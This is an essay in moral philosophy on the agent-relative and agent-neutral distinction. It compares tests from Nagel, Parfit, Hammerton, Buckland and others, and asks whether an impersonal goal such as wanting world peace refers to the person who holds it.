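# Agent-relative and agent-neutral value, and whether impersonal goals refer to the agent who holds them

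## What does it mean for a goal to be agent-relative or agent-neutral?

Philosophers call a goal agent-relative if a full general statement of it has to refer to the person who holds it, and agent-neutral if it does not. The goal that one's own children thrive is agent-relative, while the goal that children thrive is agent-neutral. Philosophers apply the same distinction to reasons, values, moral rules and moral theories, and it has been standard in ethics since the 1970s.

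Anna wants world peace. Beatriz, who is Colombian, wants her own country to be at peace. Clara wants to be the one who makes peace. They might work in the same office and sign the same petitions, and for long periods an observer couldn't tell their goals apart. But if another mediator has a better chance of ending a war than Clara has, Anna will want Clara to step aside, though Clara's own goal gives her no reason to. If a treaty would end four wars elsewhere but prolong the one in Colombia, Anna's goal gives her a reason to support it, while Beatriz's gives her a reason to oppose it.

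Anna's and Clara's goals differ in their content, which is what would have to be true for a goal to succeed. Content is separate from who has the goal and why. Anna's wish is her own just as much as Clara's is. But it seems that one could describe a world in which Anna's wish has come true without mentioning Anna, while any such description for Clara's wish would have to mention Clara. A goal like Anna's, which seems to refer to no particular person, is an impersonal goal, though several philosophical arguments purport to show that there are no such goals.

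### Reasons, values and aims

In this literature, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a phone call that would make a friend happy. If the reason to call is just that somebody would be happier, it is agent-neutral, and there is an equally good reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it as much. If it matters that the person is the caller's own friend, the reason is agent-relative, because it can't be stated in general form without referring to the caller.

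The kind of value that matters for goals belongs to outcomes, which can be better or worse than one another. An outcome has agent-neutral value if it is simply good, and agent-relative value if it is good relative to one person but perhaps not to another. *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton 2017) defends the idea of agent-relative value against critics who find no precedent for it in ordinary moral thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jörg Löschke argues that agent-relative reasons could be valid even if all value were neutral, because the strength of a reason can depend on the agent's perspective on that value. So calling peace a neutral good does not settle whether Beatriz has a special reason to start with Colombia.

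An aim is simply a goal, something an agent tries to bring about. It is also the notion that yields the easiest test.

### Nagel's distinction and Parfit's test

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel drew this distinction between reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He called a reason "subjective" if its general form mentions the agent whose reason it is and "objective" if it does not, and he expressed the difference in a logical formula. The names were poorly chosen, because "subjective" suggests taste or opinion, and a parent's reason to feed her own child doesn't depend on either.

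The British philosopher Derek Parfit replaced Nagel's terms with "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the new terms to his *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hammerton traces them to *Prudence, Morality, and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1978 lecture that the British Academy printed in its proceedings for 1979. Nagel adopted Parfit's terms in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and they are still in use.

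Parfit's test needs no formal logic. He wrote in 1984 that a moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. We can apply this to a single goal by imagining that everybody holds it and counting the outcomes they would want. If everybody held Anna's goal, they would all want one outcome, world peace. If everybody held Beatriz's, Colombians would want peace in Colombia and Sudanese would want peace in Sudan, so there would be roughly as many aims as countries. If everybody held Clara's, there would be as many aims as people, and most of them would have to fail, since nobody else can end a war that Clara has already ended.

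Beatriz's compatriots share her aim, so if we asked only people in Bogotá, we might not notice that it is agent-relative. We therefore have to consider whether everybody shares it. Parfit accepted that an agent-relative reason could also be a reason for other people; he claimed only that it may not be.

A rule is agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aim and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Pronouns are an unreliable guide to which kind a rule is, as some of the ten moral rules that Hammerton classifies show, half of them relative and half neutral. The rule that each agent must ensure that parents care for their children contains the word "their" but is agent-neutral, because everyone under it has the same aim, that all parents care for their children. The rule that each agent must not kill innocent people contains no pronoun but is agent-relative. Alfred's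 aim is that Alfred does not kill, Sita's aim is that Sita does not kill, and neither may kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two. The same distinction applies to peace. A conscientious objector who refuses to fight even when fighting would shorten the war has an agent-relative aim. Someone who wants as little fighting as possible, and would join in if that reduced the total, has an agent-neutral one.

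An aim can be agent-neutral without being gentle or even decent. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling note in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) that a person who aims to promote parental care as such must neglect her own children if doing so would increase the total amount of parental care. One of Hammerton's neutral rules is that each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. This rule is agent-neutral because it gives everyone under it a common aim.

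Some philosophers object that Parfit's test works only where a rule gives people aims, and that "do not kill" may give them an aim only metaphorically. This is a real difficulty for moral theory, but it hardly matters for goals, because a goal is an aim. The more serious limitation, for the question of world peace, is that anyone using the test must already be able to tell when two people have the same aim. Someone who thinks Anna's goal is secretly about Anna will say that two people who both "want world peace" have different aims. The test then makes the dispute clear but does not settle it.

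### Relative does not mean selfish

An agent-relative goal need not be selfish. C. D. Broad explained why in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), long before the term "agent-relative" existed. Broad was answering G. E. Moore's argument that ethical egoism contradicts itself, and he began by laying out some possible views. An extreme egoist holds that each person's only ultimate obligation is to herself. An extreme altruist holds that each person's only ultimate obligation is to others. A neutralist holds that everyone should produce the greatest balance of good over bad experiences, no matter whose they are.

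Broad observed that neutralists believe there is one state of affairs that everybody ought ultimately to aim at, whereas egoists and altruists believe there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents. Each egoist aims at his own good. Each altruist aims at the good of everybody except himself, which is a slightly different group for each altruist. Altruism is therefore agent-relative, even though it is about the most self-denying goal anyone could have. A neutralist, by contrast, sometimes has a duty to benefit herself at another person's expense, when doing so adds more to the total good than anything else she could do.

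Hammerton thinks Broad did not reach the general distinction, because neutralism is only one kind of agent-neutral theory and egoism only one of many agent-relative theories. That is a fair criticism of Broad's categories, but his way of counting ultimate ends looks much like the test Parfit gave some forty years later.

Broad thought that common sense favors "self-referential altruism", concern for others that depends on how they are related to oneself, over any of the three. He pictured each person at the centre of a number of concentric circles. The innermost contains the people and groups to whom she has the most urgent obligations, such as her parents, her children and her benefactors. Farther out are those with a moderate claim on her, and the outermost circle contains the people and animals to whom she owes only what Broad called "common humanity". He thought that common sense treats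 the obligation to make oneself happy as extremely weak, while duties to others can require even giving one's life for a group. These duties are self-referential because they are based on her relation to the people she owes them to, as when she owes something to a child because the child is hers.

Broad, writing in wartime, took his main example from nations. On the common-sense view, an Englishman may be obliged to sacrifice himself for England but not for Germany, and the reverse holds for a German. Broad was struck that people on each side accept that the other side has this obligation, even when it works to their own side's disadvantage. He took this to suggest that the obligation is genuine, though limited, and not just a prejudice in favour of one's own country.

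He argued that societies whose members make sacrifices only for their own group would tend to outlast societies with no such limit, so people would probably find self-referential altruism self-evident even if neutralism were true. The outlook's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Its popularity does show that the outlook is coherent and common, and that a person can hold it without being selfish. Beatriz, who might die for Colombia, is a self-referential altruist.

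### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Philosophers use words like "relative", "objective" and "universal" for several different contrasts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says philosophers confuse these contrasts depressingly often. Four of them are relevant to the goal of world peace.

Universality requires treating like cases alike, so anyone who says that Beatriz has a certain reason must say the same of everybody in relevantly similar circumstances. Egoism meets this requirement, since on that view every agent has reason to promote her own welfare. McNaughton and Rawling write in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the egoist offers reasons to all agents but a distinct aim to each. So the fact that everyone ought to do something does not make it agent-neutral.

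A principle is general if it contains no proper names. Suppose that Dirk, a Dutch friend of Beatriz's, believes that everyone should help to bring peace to Colombia. His principle contains a proper name, so it is not general, but it is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim. Beatriz's principle, that people should seek peace for their own countries, is general but agent-relative.

Bernard Williams's distinction between internal and external reasons concerns what makes something a reason. For Williams, a reason is internal if it counts as a reason because of its connection to the agent's desires, intentions and other motives, and external otherwise. If people sometimes have reason to do what their own culture demands, whether or not they care about its demands, that reason is external. It is also agent-relative, since it refers to the agent's own culture. Similarly, someone may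 hold that Anna has reason to work for peace only because she cares about it, and still describe what she has reason to promote without mentioning her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two distinctions, because a theory of what gives a principle its authority is separate from what the principle directs people to do.

Appraiser relativism is the view that the truth of a value judgment depends on who makes it. "That war was wrong" could then be true when Anna says it and false when a general says it, even though the facts about the war are the same. Agent-relativity does not have this consequence. Broad's Englishman and German rightly disagree about whom to fight for, but they agree that a German has a special obligation to Germany. The truth of that judgment does not depend on which of them makes it.

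### "I", "my" and "now"

Beatriz could have stated her goal in Dirk's words, as "that Colombia be at peace", and for most purposes it would have made no difference. But suppose she learns that her records were mixed up and she is really Peruvian. If her goal was that *her own* country be at peace, it now concerns Peru. "My", like "I", "here" and "now", is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Now suppose that Clara loses her memory in an accident and reads in the newspaper that one Clara Lindqvist has ended a war. She may be pleased for Lindqvist and still wish that she herself had done something of the kind, without realising that she has. Philosophers call a belief or desire about oneself as oneself *de se*, Latin for "of oneself". Clara's ambition is *de se*, and no description of the peacemaker, however detailed, captures it until she can add "and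 that is me". Philosophers disagree about whether such thoughts are about a special class of indexical facts or are just another way of grasping ordinary ones. On the latter view, the fact that a beer now would make *me* happy is the same as the fact that a beer at a certain date and time would make a certain named person happy. On either view, someone can have the *de se* attitude without the corresponding attitude about a named person, or the reverse.

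### Four routes from world peace back to the person who wants it

Clara's goal is plainly about Clara, and Beatriz's is indirectly about Beatriz, but Anna's does not seem to be about Anna. Each argument that it is about her starts from a fact about Anna, or at least a respectable theory about her, and needs a further step to reach a conclusion about the content of what she wants.

- Anna must act. She can pursue peace only by doing something herself, so perhaps her aim is really that *she* bring peace about, and she is a more modest Clara.
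- The desire is Anna's own. If peace comes, she gets what she wanted, and perhaps her own satisfaction was what she was after all along.
- Anna lives in the world in question. She wants peace in *this* world, the one she inhabits, and "this world" may be an indexical much like "here".
- The value comes from Anna's attitudes. If peace is good only because she and others care about it, then perhaps a complete statement of what she is promoting has to mention her caring.

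## How can one test whether a goal refers to its holder?

Parfit's test requires someone to judge whether two people want the same outcome. Several philosophers have tried to avoid that judgment by writing out a reason or rule in a standard form and checking whether a particular part of it refers to the agent. They designed these forms for reasons and moral rules, so the forms need some adapting to fit goals.

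We can try these tests on three goals. Anna wants peace, and Beatriz wants peace for her own country. Emil, a conscientious objector, wants to be peaceful himself, so he will not fight even when his fighting would end a war sooner.

### Nagel's free-agent variable

Nagel's 1970 formula pairs every reason with a description, R, of the events that the reason favours. For every person x and every event A, if R is true of A, then x has some reason to promote A. (Nagel wrote p where most later authors write x.) The reason is agent-relative if R mentions x and agent-neutral otherwise. Nagel called an x inside R a free-agent variable. It is "free" because the phrase that governs it, "for every person x", is outside R.

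Here are the principles behind the three goals in Nagel's form:

- Anna's: for every x and every A, if A would bring the world nearer to peace, x has reason to promote A.
- Beatriz's: for every x and every A, if A would bring x's country nearer to peace, x has reason to promote A.
- Emil's: for every x and every A, if A is x's own refusal to fight, x has reason to promote A.

The test is whether x appears in a principle's "if" clause, and in Anna's it does not. All three principles end with "x has reason to promote A", but that x doesn't count, because every reason is a reason for someone.

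Nagel used "promote" broadly enough that doing something counts as promoting it, so Emil promotes his refusal to fight by refusing. According to Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, Nagel also held that people who cannot promote such an event should at least want it to happen. That makes the formula easier to use for goals, since a prisoner can want world peace as much as a diplomat can.

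### Pettit's pronouns, and the names that can replace them

In 1987 Philip Pettit tested the individual reason rather than the general principle. On his account, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. His examples are that the agent promised to do something, that doing so is in his interest, and that doing so would help his children. Beatriz supports a treaty because it would bring peace to *her* country, so her reason is agent-relative. Anna supports it because it would end some wars, which can be stated without a pronoun that refers to her, so her reason is agent-neutral.

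Michael Ridge, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the distinction, objects that a name can replace the pronoun. In his example, he could state his reason for having a beer as "a beer now would make me happy", while somebody else could give the date and time and say that the beer would make MR happy. If there are no special indexical facts, both sentences state the same fact, and if reasons are facts, the sentence about MR fully states the reason without a pronoun. An egoistic reason, which is clearly agent-relative, would then count as neutral. So would every other relative reason, including Beatriz's, since "it would bring peace to my country" becomes "it would bring peace to Colombia".

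Pettit could answer that a reason is a fact together with a particular way of grasping it, or that some facts are irreducibly indexical. Ridge objects that a test which works only for people who hold one of these views excludes too many reasonable views about what reasons are, though he does not argue that either is false. Buckland also defends the distinction for reasons understood as facts. In *Normative Reasons Qua Facts and the Agent-Neutral/relative Dichotomy* (2017), he draws it between statements that express the salient features of those facts. On that approach, one could presumably say that the sentence about MR leaves out a salient feature, namely that MR is the person deciding whether to have the beer.

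Nagel's form avoids this problem because the name and the pronoun generalize differently, even though they may state the same fact in Beatriz's own case. If we replace "x's country" with "Colombia", we get the principle that everyone has reason to promote peace in Colombia. This is Dirk's principle, and it gives Sudanese and Norwegians an aim that Beatriz's does not.

To test whether a goal refers to its holder, we can replace the pronoun in the goal with a name and ask whether the person would still have the same goal if she turned out to be wrong about who she is or where she comes from. Beatriz's discovery that she is Peruvian is a test of this kind, and she may not know in advance whether her goal would shift to Peru. Some people love a place for what it is and would still love it after losing every tie to it. Anna's goal has no pronoun to replace, unless "the world" really means "this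 world", and whether it does depends on how one describes possible worlds.

### Principles that allow exceptions

Nagel's general form depends on the claim that whatever is a reason in one situation is a reason in every situation. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, reject this claim because they believe that a consideration can be a reason in one situation and no reason at all in another. For example, a son has a reason to kiss his father on the cheek if it would please him, but sadistic pleasure may give nobody a reason to do anything. Similarly, the fact that an agreement would bring peace is normally a reason to sign it, but perhaps not if the peace consists in one side's enslavement. Particularism also raises a problem for Parfit's version. If some detail of another person's situation can always cancel a reason, then no reason is guaranteed to carry over from one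 person to the next, and all reasons count as relative on his version.

Ridge answers with what he and Sean McKeever call default principles. These don't list the possible exceptions but make room for all of them at once. Slightly reworded, and with the letters changed to match Nagel's formula, his example comes to this:

> For all agents x, actions A and facts F: if F is the fact that x's doing A would promote pleasure, then F is a reason for x to do A, unless some other feature of the situation explains why it isn't one.

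This principle is agent-neutral. If "pleasure" becomes "x's pleasure", it is agent-relative. The x in "x's doing A" is in both versions, and Ridge discounts it as trivial, because nobody can have a reason to do what only someone else could do. (One argument against impersonal goals holds that it isn't trivial at all.)

Ridge argues that this generous escape clause does not make every default principle true. Consider the silly principle that an act is wrong because it takes place in a leap year, unless some feature of the situation explains why the leap year doesn't matter. If any explanation counted, the exception would always apply and the principle would never be false, since there is surely always some explanation of why the leap year doesn't matter. But Ridge holds that a feature of a situation is a contingent fact, one that might have been otherwise. Since a leap year could never count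 against an act, no contingent fact about a particular case explains why it doesn't count there. So the exception does not apply, and the principle is false.

Default principles sort the three goals just as Nagel's formula does. By this test, a theory that people should maximize happiness is agent-neutral. Surprisingly, a theory that they should maximize *expected* happiness seems to be agent-relative, because the expectations are the agent's own and the x that marks them is not trivial. Ridge sees no obvious way to block this result on any of the main definitions. He suggests that happiness may be a neutral good even though each person's reasons to promote it depend on what that person expects. Similarly, "Do whatever you expect to bring the most peace" refers to the agent, but it is a policy for pursuing Anna's goal, which is achieved if peace comes, whatever she expected.

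### What belongs inside the brackets

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling proposed in 1991 to write every moral rule in one form:

(x)(x must ensure that […])

Here "(x)" means "for every agent x", and the brackets hold whatever the rule requires to be so. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, calls this the most influential formal account and tries it on the ten rules he uses as standard cases. Four of them go into the form like this, with the arrow meaning "if … then":

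| Rule | What goes in the brackets | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent must not kill innocent people | x does not kill innocent people | relative |
| Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people | (y)(y does not kill innocent people) | neutral |
| Each agent must care for her children | (y)(y is x's child → x cares for y) | relative |
| Each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents | (y)(z)(y is a child of z → z cares for y) | neutral |

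A rule is agent-relative if an x that cannot be eliminated occurs inside the brackets, and agent-neutral otherwise. The form correctly classifies the rule about parents in general as agent-neutral, because the rule's "their" becomes z, which stands for any parent and not for the agent under the rule. Hammerton notes that Pettit's definition and Nagel's later one (1986) both seem to count this rule as relative.

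McNaughton and Rawling also argued for examining rules rather than individual reasons, an argument that Buckland (2021) quotes and disputes in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*. In the example, Alan reads to his young daughter Betty because he believes that parents should look after their own children. A full statement of his reason may have to mention that Betty is his daughter and that he is the one reading, so Pettit would count it as relative. Yet Alan might believe only that parental care is good and that there should be as much of it as possible, in which case he would leave Betty if doing so got several other children their parents' attention. His reading to her doesn't reveal which he believes. Buckland answers that the general form of Alan's principle is plainly relative, and that Alan can consistently accept the neutral principle as well. But Alan can't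 follow both when they conflict. Beatriz's campaigning is just as ambiguous. She may want peace for her own country, or she may think that the world is most peaceful when people tend to their own countries. Only a case where tending to her own country wasn't the best way to promote world peace would show which.

The condition that the x cannot be eliminated is needed because one can add an x to a neutral rule without changing what the rule requires. For example, the rule that x must ensure that [x ensures that nobody kills innocent people] is equivalent to the rule that x must ensure that [nobody kills innocent people], so the extra x does not make the rule agent-relative. The x in "x's child" cannot be eliminated, because any version of the rule without it is a different rule.

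The trick works less well for goals. Ensuring that one ensures something is the same as ensuring it, but wanting to bring something about differs from wanting it to happen. Clara, for example, wants to be the one who makes peace. An x in the content of a goal can therefore be eliminated only if the goal would succeed in exactly the same circumstances without it.

### A failed assassin and a busy superhero

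Hammerton accepts the idea of looking for x inside the brackets but thinks "ensure" is the wrong verb for many rules, starting with prohibitions. In one example, Lee fires a rifle at the President's head, expecting to kill him, but the President happens to turn his head and the bullet misses. Lee has not killed the President, but he can hardly claim to have *ensured* this. Similarly, no one alive today has killed Napoleon, but none of us ensured that, since he died in 1821. So one can obey "do not kill" without obeying "ensure that you do not kill", and translating the first into the second changes the rule.

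Hammerton's other objection concerns rules about maximizing and minimizing. Clark Kent spends his life preventing the killing of innocent people. When villains strike in two places at once, he goes where he can save more people, so a few innocent people still die. He has followed the rule to minimize killing, but he has not ensured that nobody kills.

McNaughton and Rawling can reply that "ensure" is short for "ensure to the best of one's abilities", as they say elsewhere. But they attach this qualification to every rule, and John Skorupski pointed out that it weakens the prohibitions. "Do not kill" would become "keep your own killings to a minimum", which would permit one killing now to avoid committing two later. Besides, someone can minimize killing without ensuring anything. A villain who means to do harm might accidentally do the act that saves the most lives.

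Hammerton's remedy is to let the verb vary. For prohibitions he considers "make it the case that", which copes with Lee, whose shot at that exact moment did make it the case that he missed. It fails for Napoleon, because it implies that something we do or omit causes us not to kill him. "Bring it about that" and "see to it that" fail for the same reason. He settles on "act such that", which means roughly that one's acts and omissions are consistent with the thing's being so. For minimizing rules he uses "bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that". His definition then has a blank for the verb:

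(x)(x must {verb} that […])

As before, the rule is relative if the brackets contain an x that cannot be eliminated. This test classifies all ten rules as most philosophers expect.

Buckland thinks this success depends on assumptions that the definition does not state. He compares two versions of one rule:

- (x)(x must bring it about, as far as x can, that [murders are as few as possible])
- (x)(x must act such that [x minimises murders in the world])

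Anyone who obeys one version of the rule also obeys the other, but only the "x minimises" version has an x in the brackets. Buckland argues that Hammerton has no neutral reason to prefer the version without it. Following Dancy, he asks which version holds because of the other. He suspects that the version without the x holds because of the "x minimises" version, since rules address individual agents. In that case, even the utilitarian rule to maximize everyone's well-being would be agent-relative.

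Hammerton's definition settles how to classify a rule. A rule is relative only if every equivalent version contains x, so one version without x is enough to make it neutral. The definition doesn't settle which version explains the other, but a rule can be neutral either way.

The blank for the verb seems to me a more serious weakness. Hammerton allows verbs defined by stipulation. Someone could therefore stipulate that to "abstain that" something happens is to take no part in its happening, and write Emil's rule as "(x)(x must abstain that [people fight])". The square brackets now contain no x, so the standard example of an agent-relative rule counts as neutral, although the reference to the agent has only moved into the verb. Hammerton could forbid such verbs, but he would have to say which ones, and it is hard to see how he could without relying on the distinction he set out to define.

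Goals avoid this problem because they always take the same verb. The form for a goal is:

(x)(x wants it to be so that […])

The brackets hold the goal's content. Neither of Hammerton's objections applies, because wanting something does not require ensuring it. A person can get what she wants by luck, as Lee's bullet missed by luck, and can fail to get it after doing everything possible, as Clark Kent does. In this form, Anna's brackets contain "every country is at peace", Beatriz's contain "x's country is at peace" and Emil's contain "x does not fight". Beatriz's and Emil's goals are relative, and Anna's is neutral.

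### The last chocolate on the table

The disagreement about Emil goes back to Skorupski's *Agent-Neutrality, Consequentialism, Utilitarianism … A Terminological Note* (1995), which objected to calling every ethics of duties and prohibitions agent-relative. Skorupski's definition resembles Nagel's but covers reasons to *do* acts, not reasons to *promote* events. On this definition, "that it is an act of fighting" is an agent-neutral reason not to do something, because the description of the act doesn't mention x.

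Broome (1995), in *Skorupski on agent-neutrality*, replied with an example in which one chocolate is left on the table and eating it would benefit whoever eats it. Each person present has that reason to eat it, and the description "benefits whoever does it" contains no x, so Skorupski must call the reason neutral. But it is an egoist's reason, and it puts everyone in the room in competition. In Nagel's form, the same description gives each person a reason to promote *somebody's* eating the chocolate, which is a common aim and rightly counts as neutral.

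Broome makes a similar point about promises. "Keep promises" gives a reason only to the person whose promise it is, while "maximize the keeping of promises" gives everybody a reason to see that she keeps it. Skorupski's definition classifies both as neutral. Treating my eating the chocolate and your eating it as separate acts doesn't help, because then only one person could ever have a reason to do a given act, and no such reason could be neutral. Broome concludes that nobody can define agent-neutrality satisfactorily in terms of reasons to do things.

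According to Buckland, Skorupski answered that "whoever does it" is ambiguous. Suppose there is one beer left at a party. If the thought is that some person or other would benefit from drinking it, that is a strange reason for *me* to drink it, more like that of a boy who dislikes cake but eats the last slice to upset his sister. If the thought is that anybody at all would benefit, an egoist can agree that he has reason to drink the beer, but only because it follows that *he* would benefit. His reason, properly stated, therefore refers to him, which makes it agent-relative by Skorupski's definition.

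Buckland partly accepts both views. Some neutral reasons come from generalizing a relative one. For example, I have reason to drink the beer because it would benefit me, so others have reason to help me get it. These must be reasons to promote, since others would not help me by drinking it themselves. But reasons that were neutral to begin with, such as the reason to do what most increases general happiness, can be reasons to do. Buckland therefore prefers Skorupski's formulation on the whole, though he notes that Skorupski used it inconsistently, counting the reason not to lie as neutral in one place and as relative in another.

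Buckland's own test is to delete the reference to the agent and see whether anything is lost. "That y is x's child is a reason for x to care for y" loses its point if the reason becomes "that y is a child", so it is relative. "That A is x's lie is a reason for x not to tell it" loses nothing if the reason becomes "that A is a lie", so it is neutral. He calls the parent's kind of relativity "object" relativity, because it rests on a relation to some object of concern, such as a child, a promise or an ambition. He calls the liar's kind "author" relativity and doesn't think it is genuine. In his 2021 paper he explains the difference by scope, since "do not murder" applies to everyone whatever their relations to others, while "look after your children" applies only to people who have children.

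Under this test, Beatriz's goal is still relative and Anna's is still neutral, but Emil's becomes neutral. This has some appeal as an account of moral prohibitions, because the same kind of act is forbidden to everybody. Buckland adds that the remaining reference to the agent is trivial, since nobody else could commit Emil's acts for him.

This test works badly for goals, though. The deletion looks harmless in the example of the lie because the rest of the sentence says that there is a reason *for x not to tell it*, which still identifies x as the one who acts. The content of a goal has no second mention of the agent. Emil's goal succeeds if he stays out of the fighting, even while a war goes on around him, and another objector's goal succeeds under different conditions. In Clara's case, "That A is x's making of peace is a reason for x to do it" survives the deletion, so her goal would be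 as neutral as Anna's, although Anna would step aside for a better mediator and Clara would not. As Broome's chocolate example shows, the test goes wrong because a hundred people who each want to be the one who makes peace have a hundred different aims.

### Is there one distinction to test for?

Some philosophers doubt that all these tests test for the same thing. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, observes that philosophers don't even agree on what kind of thing is relative or neutral. Nagel applies the distinction to values, reasons and principles, Parfit to theories, McNaughton and Rawling to rules and reasons, and Skorupski to predicates. This probably explains some of the disagreement about Emil. Buckland asks whom a prohibition applies to and Broome asks what people have reason to bring about, so they could both be right.

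Mark Schroeder raises a deeper doubt in a 2011 paper, as Hammerton reports. We usually take "Beatriz ought to care for her children" to relate Beatriz to the proposition that Beatriz cares for Beatriz's children, and this proposition differs for each parent. Schroeder argues that if "ought" instead relates a person to an *action*, then the action is the same for everyone, namely caring for one's children. All moral rules would then require the same thing of all agents, and there would be no distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules. Buckland comes close to this view when he remarks that egoists share the aim of maximizing their own well-being.

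Hammerton replies that actions can themselves have propositional content. Ensuring that something is so is an action, and its content is the proposition one makes true. When we analyze "caring for one's children" this way, the content again varies from parent to parent.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it shows that the distinction depends on a particular way of counting contents. One can accurately describe Beatriz and a Sudanese colleague as wanting the same thing, to live in a country at peace, or as wanting different things, peace in Colombia and peace in Sudan. Whether a goal refers to its holder depends on what would satisfy it. A treaty that ends the fighting only in Sudan would satisfy the colleague's goal but not Beatriz's, even if both goals are described in the same words.

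### World peace in brackets

The best available test for goals is to write the goal with McNaughton and Rawling's brackets, always using the verb "wants it to be so that", and check whether an x inside the brackets affects when the goal succeeds. Anna's goal becomes "(x)(x wants it to be so that [every country is at peace])". The brackets contain no x, so her goal is agent-neutral.

Not everyone who claims to want world peace would get this result. A politician might say he wants it but oppose every settlement that his own party did not negotiate. An accurate statement of his goal would be [every country is at peace through the efforts of x's party], and the x in it can't be removed. The test applies to what a person actually wants, which may differ from what he says he wants, so one has to state the goal accurately before testing it.

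A critic who thinks that Anna's goal is covertly about Anna will say that the brackets misstate what she wants, and no formula can rule that out. But the critic must then show a case in which some fact about Anna makes her goal fail even though peace comes, or succeed even though it does not. For example, a stranger might end the last war without her help, or the war might end without her ever hearing of it, after her death, or after she has stopped caring about peace. If her goal is achieved in all of these cases, the x makes no difference to whether it is achieved.

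## Does having to act on a goal make it about the agent?

Anna can decide only what she herself will do, not what a foreign government will do or what another mediator will say to it. Peace is not an action anyone can perform, so perhaps her goal was always that she do what she can to bring peace about, rather than simply that there be peace. If so, her goal refers to her.

Put as carefully as possible, the argument has three premises:

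1. A goal differs from an idle wish because it guides what its holder decides to do.
2. A person can decide only on actions of her own, and only on those she is able to perform.
3. So whatever guides a decision must describe something that the person deciding could do.

"Every country is at peace" does not describe anything Anna could do, but "I promote peace" does. If the premises are true, her goal must be that *she* promote peace, and Dirk's must be that *he* promote it. By Parfit's test, each person would then have a different aim.

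The first two premises are plausible. Someone who claims peace as a goal but never asks what she could do about it does seem to have only a wish. The third premise is the problem, because a goal guides decisions only in combination with beliefs. Anna wants the war to end and believes that it is likelier to end if she phones a certain minister, so she phones him. Her belief has to refer to her in order to guide her action, but her goal doesn't have to, because the belief already does.

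### Different positions, one aim

Parfit wrote in 1984, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that two people who share an aim may be in different "causal situations". One may then have reason to do something that the other doesn't, simply because the other can't do it. Anna has the minister's number and Dirk doesn't, but Dirk can pay for a ceasefire monitor. They have reasons to do different things even though they want the same outcome. Parfit concluded that if this makes reasons agent-relative, then even agent-neutral reasons are agent-relative, so this sense of "agent-relative" is irrelevant to the distinction he was drawing.

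Broome shows where abilities enter the logic. If the description of an event contains no x, one can rearrange Nagel's formula to read: for every event that would bring peace nearer, everyone has reason to promote it. The same rearrangement for reasons to *do* acts yields an extra condition: for every act that would bring peace nearer, everyone *to whom the act is open* has reason to do it. The condition limits who has the reason. It leaves the description of what the act is good for unchanged. (The first version depends on an assumption that Broome attributes to Nagel, that anyone can have a reason to promote a given event.)

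Ridge treats as trivial any reference to the agent that only marks the act as one the agent could perform. This classifies reasons correctly, but a critic could fairly complain that it changes the subject. If every reason refers to the agent, that might be an important discovery about reasons, and calling the reference trivial doesn't refute it.

### Ability as an enabling condition

Rønnow-Rasmussen presses this complaint. He argues that every reason is a reason for somebody, so if a fact is a reason for me, something about the fact should explain why. "My daughter is drowning" meets this requirement because it mentions my relation to her. But "someone is drowning" has nothing to do with me, so it seems inexplicable that it should be a reason for me in particular. Saying that everyone, including me, has a reason to save the swimmer doesn't explain it, because the reason is that she is drowning,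 and how many people share that reason is no part of it.

He then offers a more direct argument. Philosophers generally accept that a person has reason to do something only if she is able to do it. If so, a full description of the fact that gives me a reason to save a drowning swimmer would have to include my ability to reach her. The same would hold for every other reason, so all reasons would be agent-relative.

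The reply that Rønnow-Rasmussen finds most promising, which he credits to an anonymous referee, relies on Dancy's distinction between favourers and enablers. In Dancy's example, the fact that I promised to do something favours doing it. Three other facts do not favour doing it but allow the promise to count: nobody forced me to make it, I am able to keep it, and I have no stronger reason against keeping it. Ability would then be an enabler. The swimmer's danger would be the reason to save her, and my being able to swim would let it be a reason for me.

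Rønnow-Rasmussen has two reservations about Dancy's distinction between reasons and enablers. First, besides ordinary reasons there may be "complete" reasons, made up of all the relevant facts at a given time. He compares a complete reason to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces all have the same shape. No piece has a special role, so none could be a mere enabler. Second, the distinction may be about explanation. People may cite one fact as the reason and leave another in the background because of what their listeners want to know. If so, the distinction would not show what reasons themselves are like. He ends up cautious about whether it can save agent-neutral reasons.

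He later considered another solution in *Subjunctive Facts and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Reason Distinction* (2010). Douglas Portmore had suggested to him that reasons are subjunctive facts, or facts about what would happen if something else were the case. An example might be that the war would end sooner if Anna phoned. One could then accept that every such fact refers to the agent in its "if" clause, and classify reasons by whether the rest of the fact refers to her too.

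The first reservation is probably less damaging than it looks. A complete reason for Anna to phone the minister would include the fact that she can phone, but also that he is awake and the line is working. Nobody would infer that her goal is about telephone lines. A fact can therefore be part of her complete reason without being part of what she is trying to achieve. McNaughton and Rawling point out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one can classify moral theories either by the aims they prescribe or by the kind of reasons they recognize. If Rønnow-Rasmussen's argument succeeded, no theory would be neutral when classified by its reasons, but many could still be neutral when classified by their aims.

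The argument is weaker still for goals, because a person can want something without being able to do anything about it. A patient too ill to hold a telephone can want the war to end. A defender of the three premises will say that she has only a wish. But if she recovers and starts making calls, the defender must say that she dropped this wish and acquired a new goal, that she help to end the war, once she could use a telephone. It is simpler to say that she still wants the war to end and can now do something about it.

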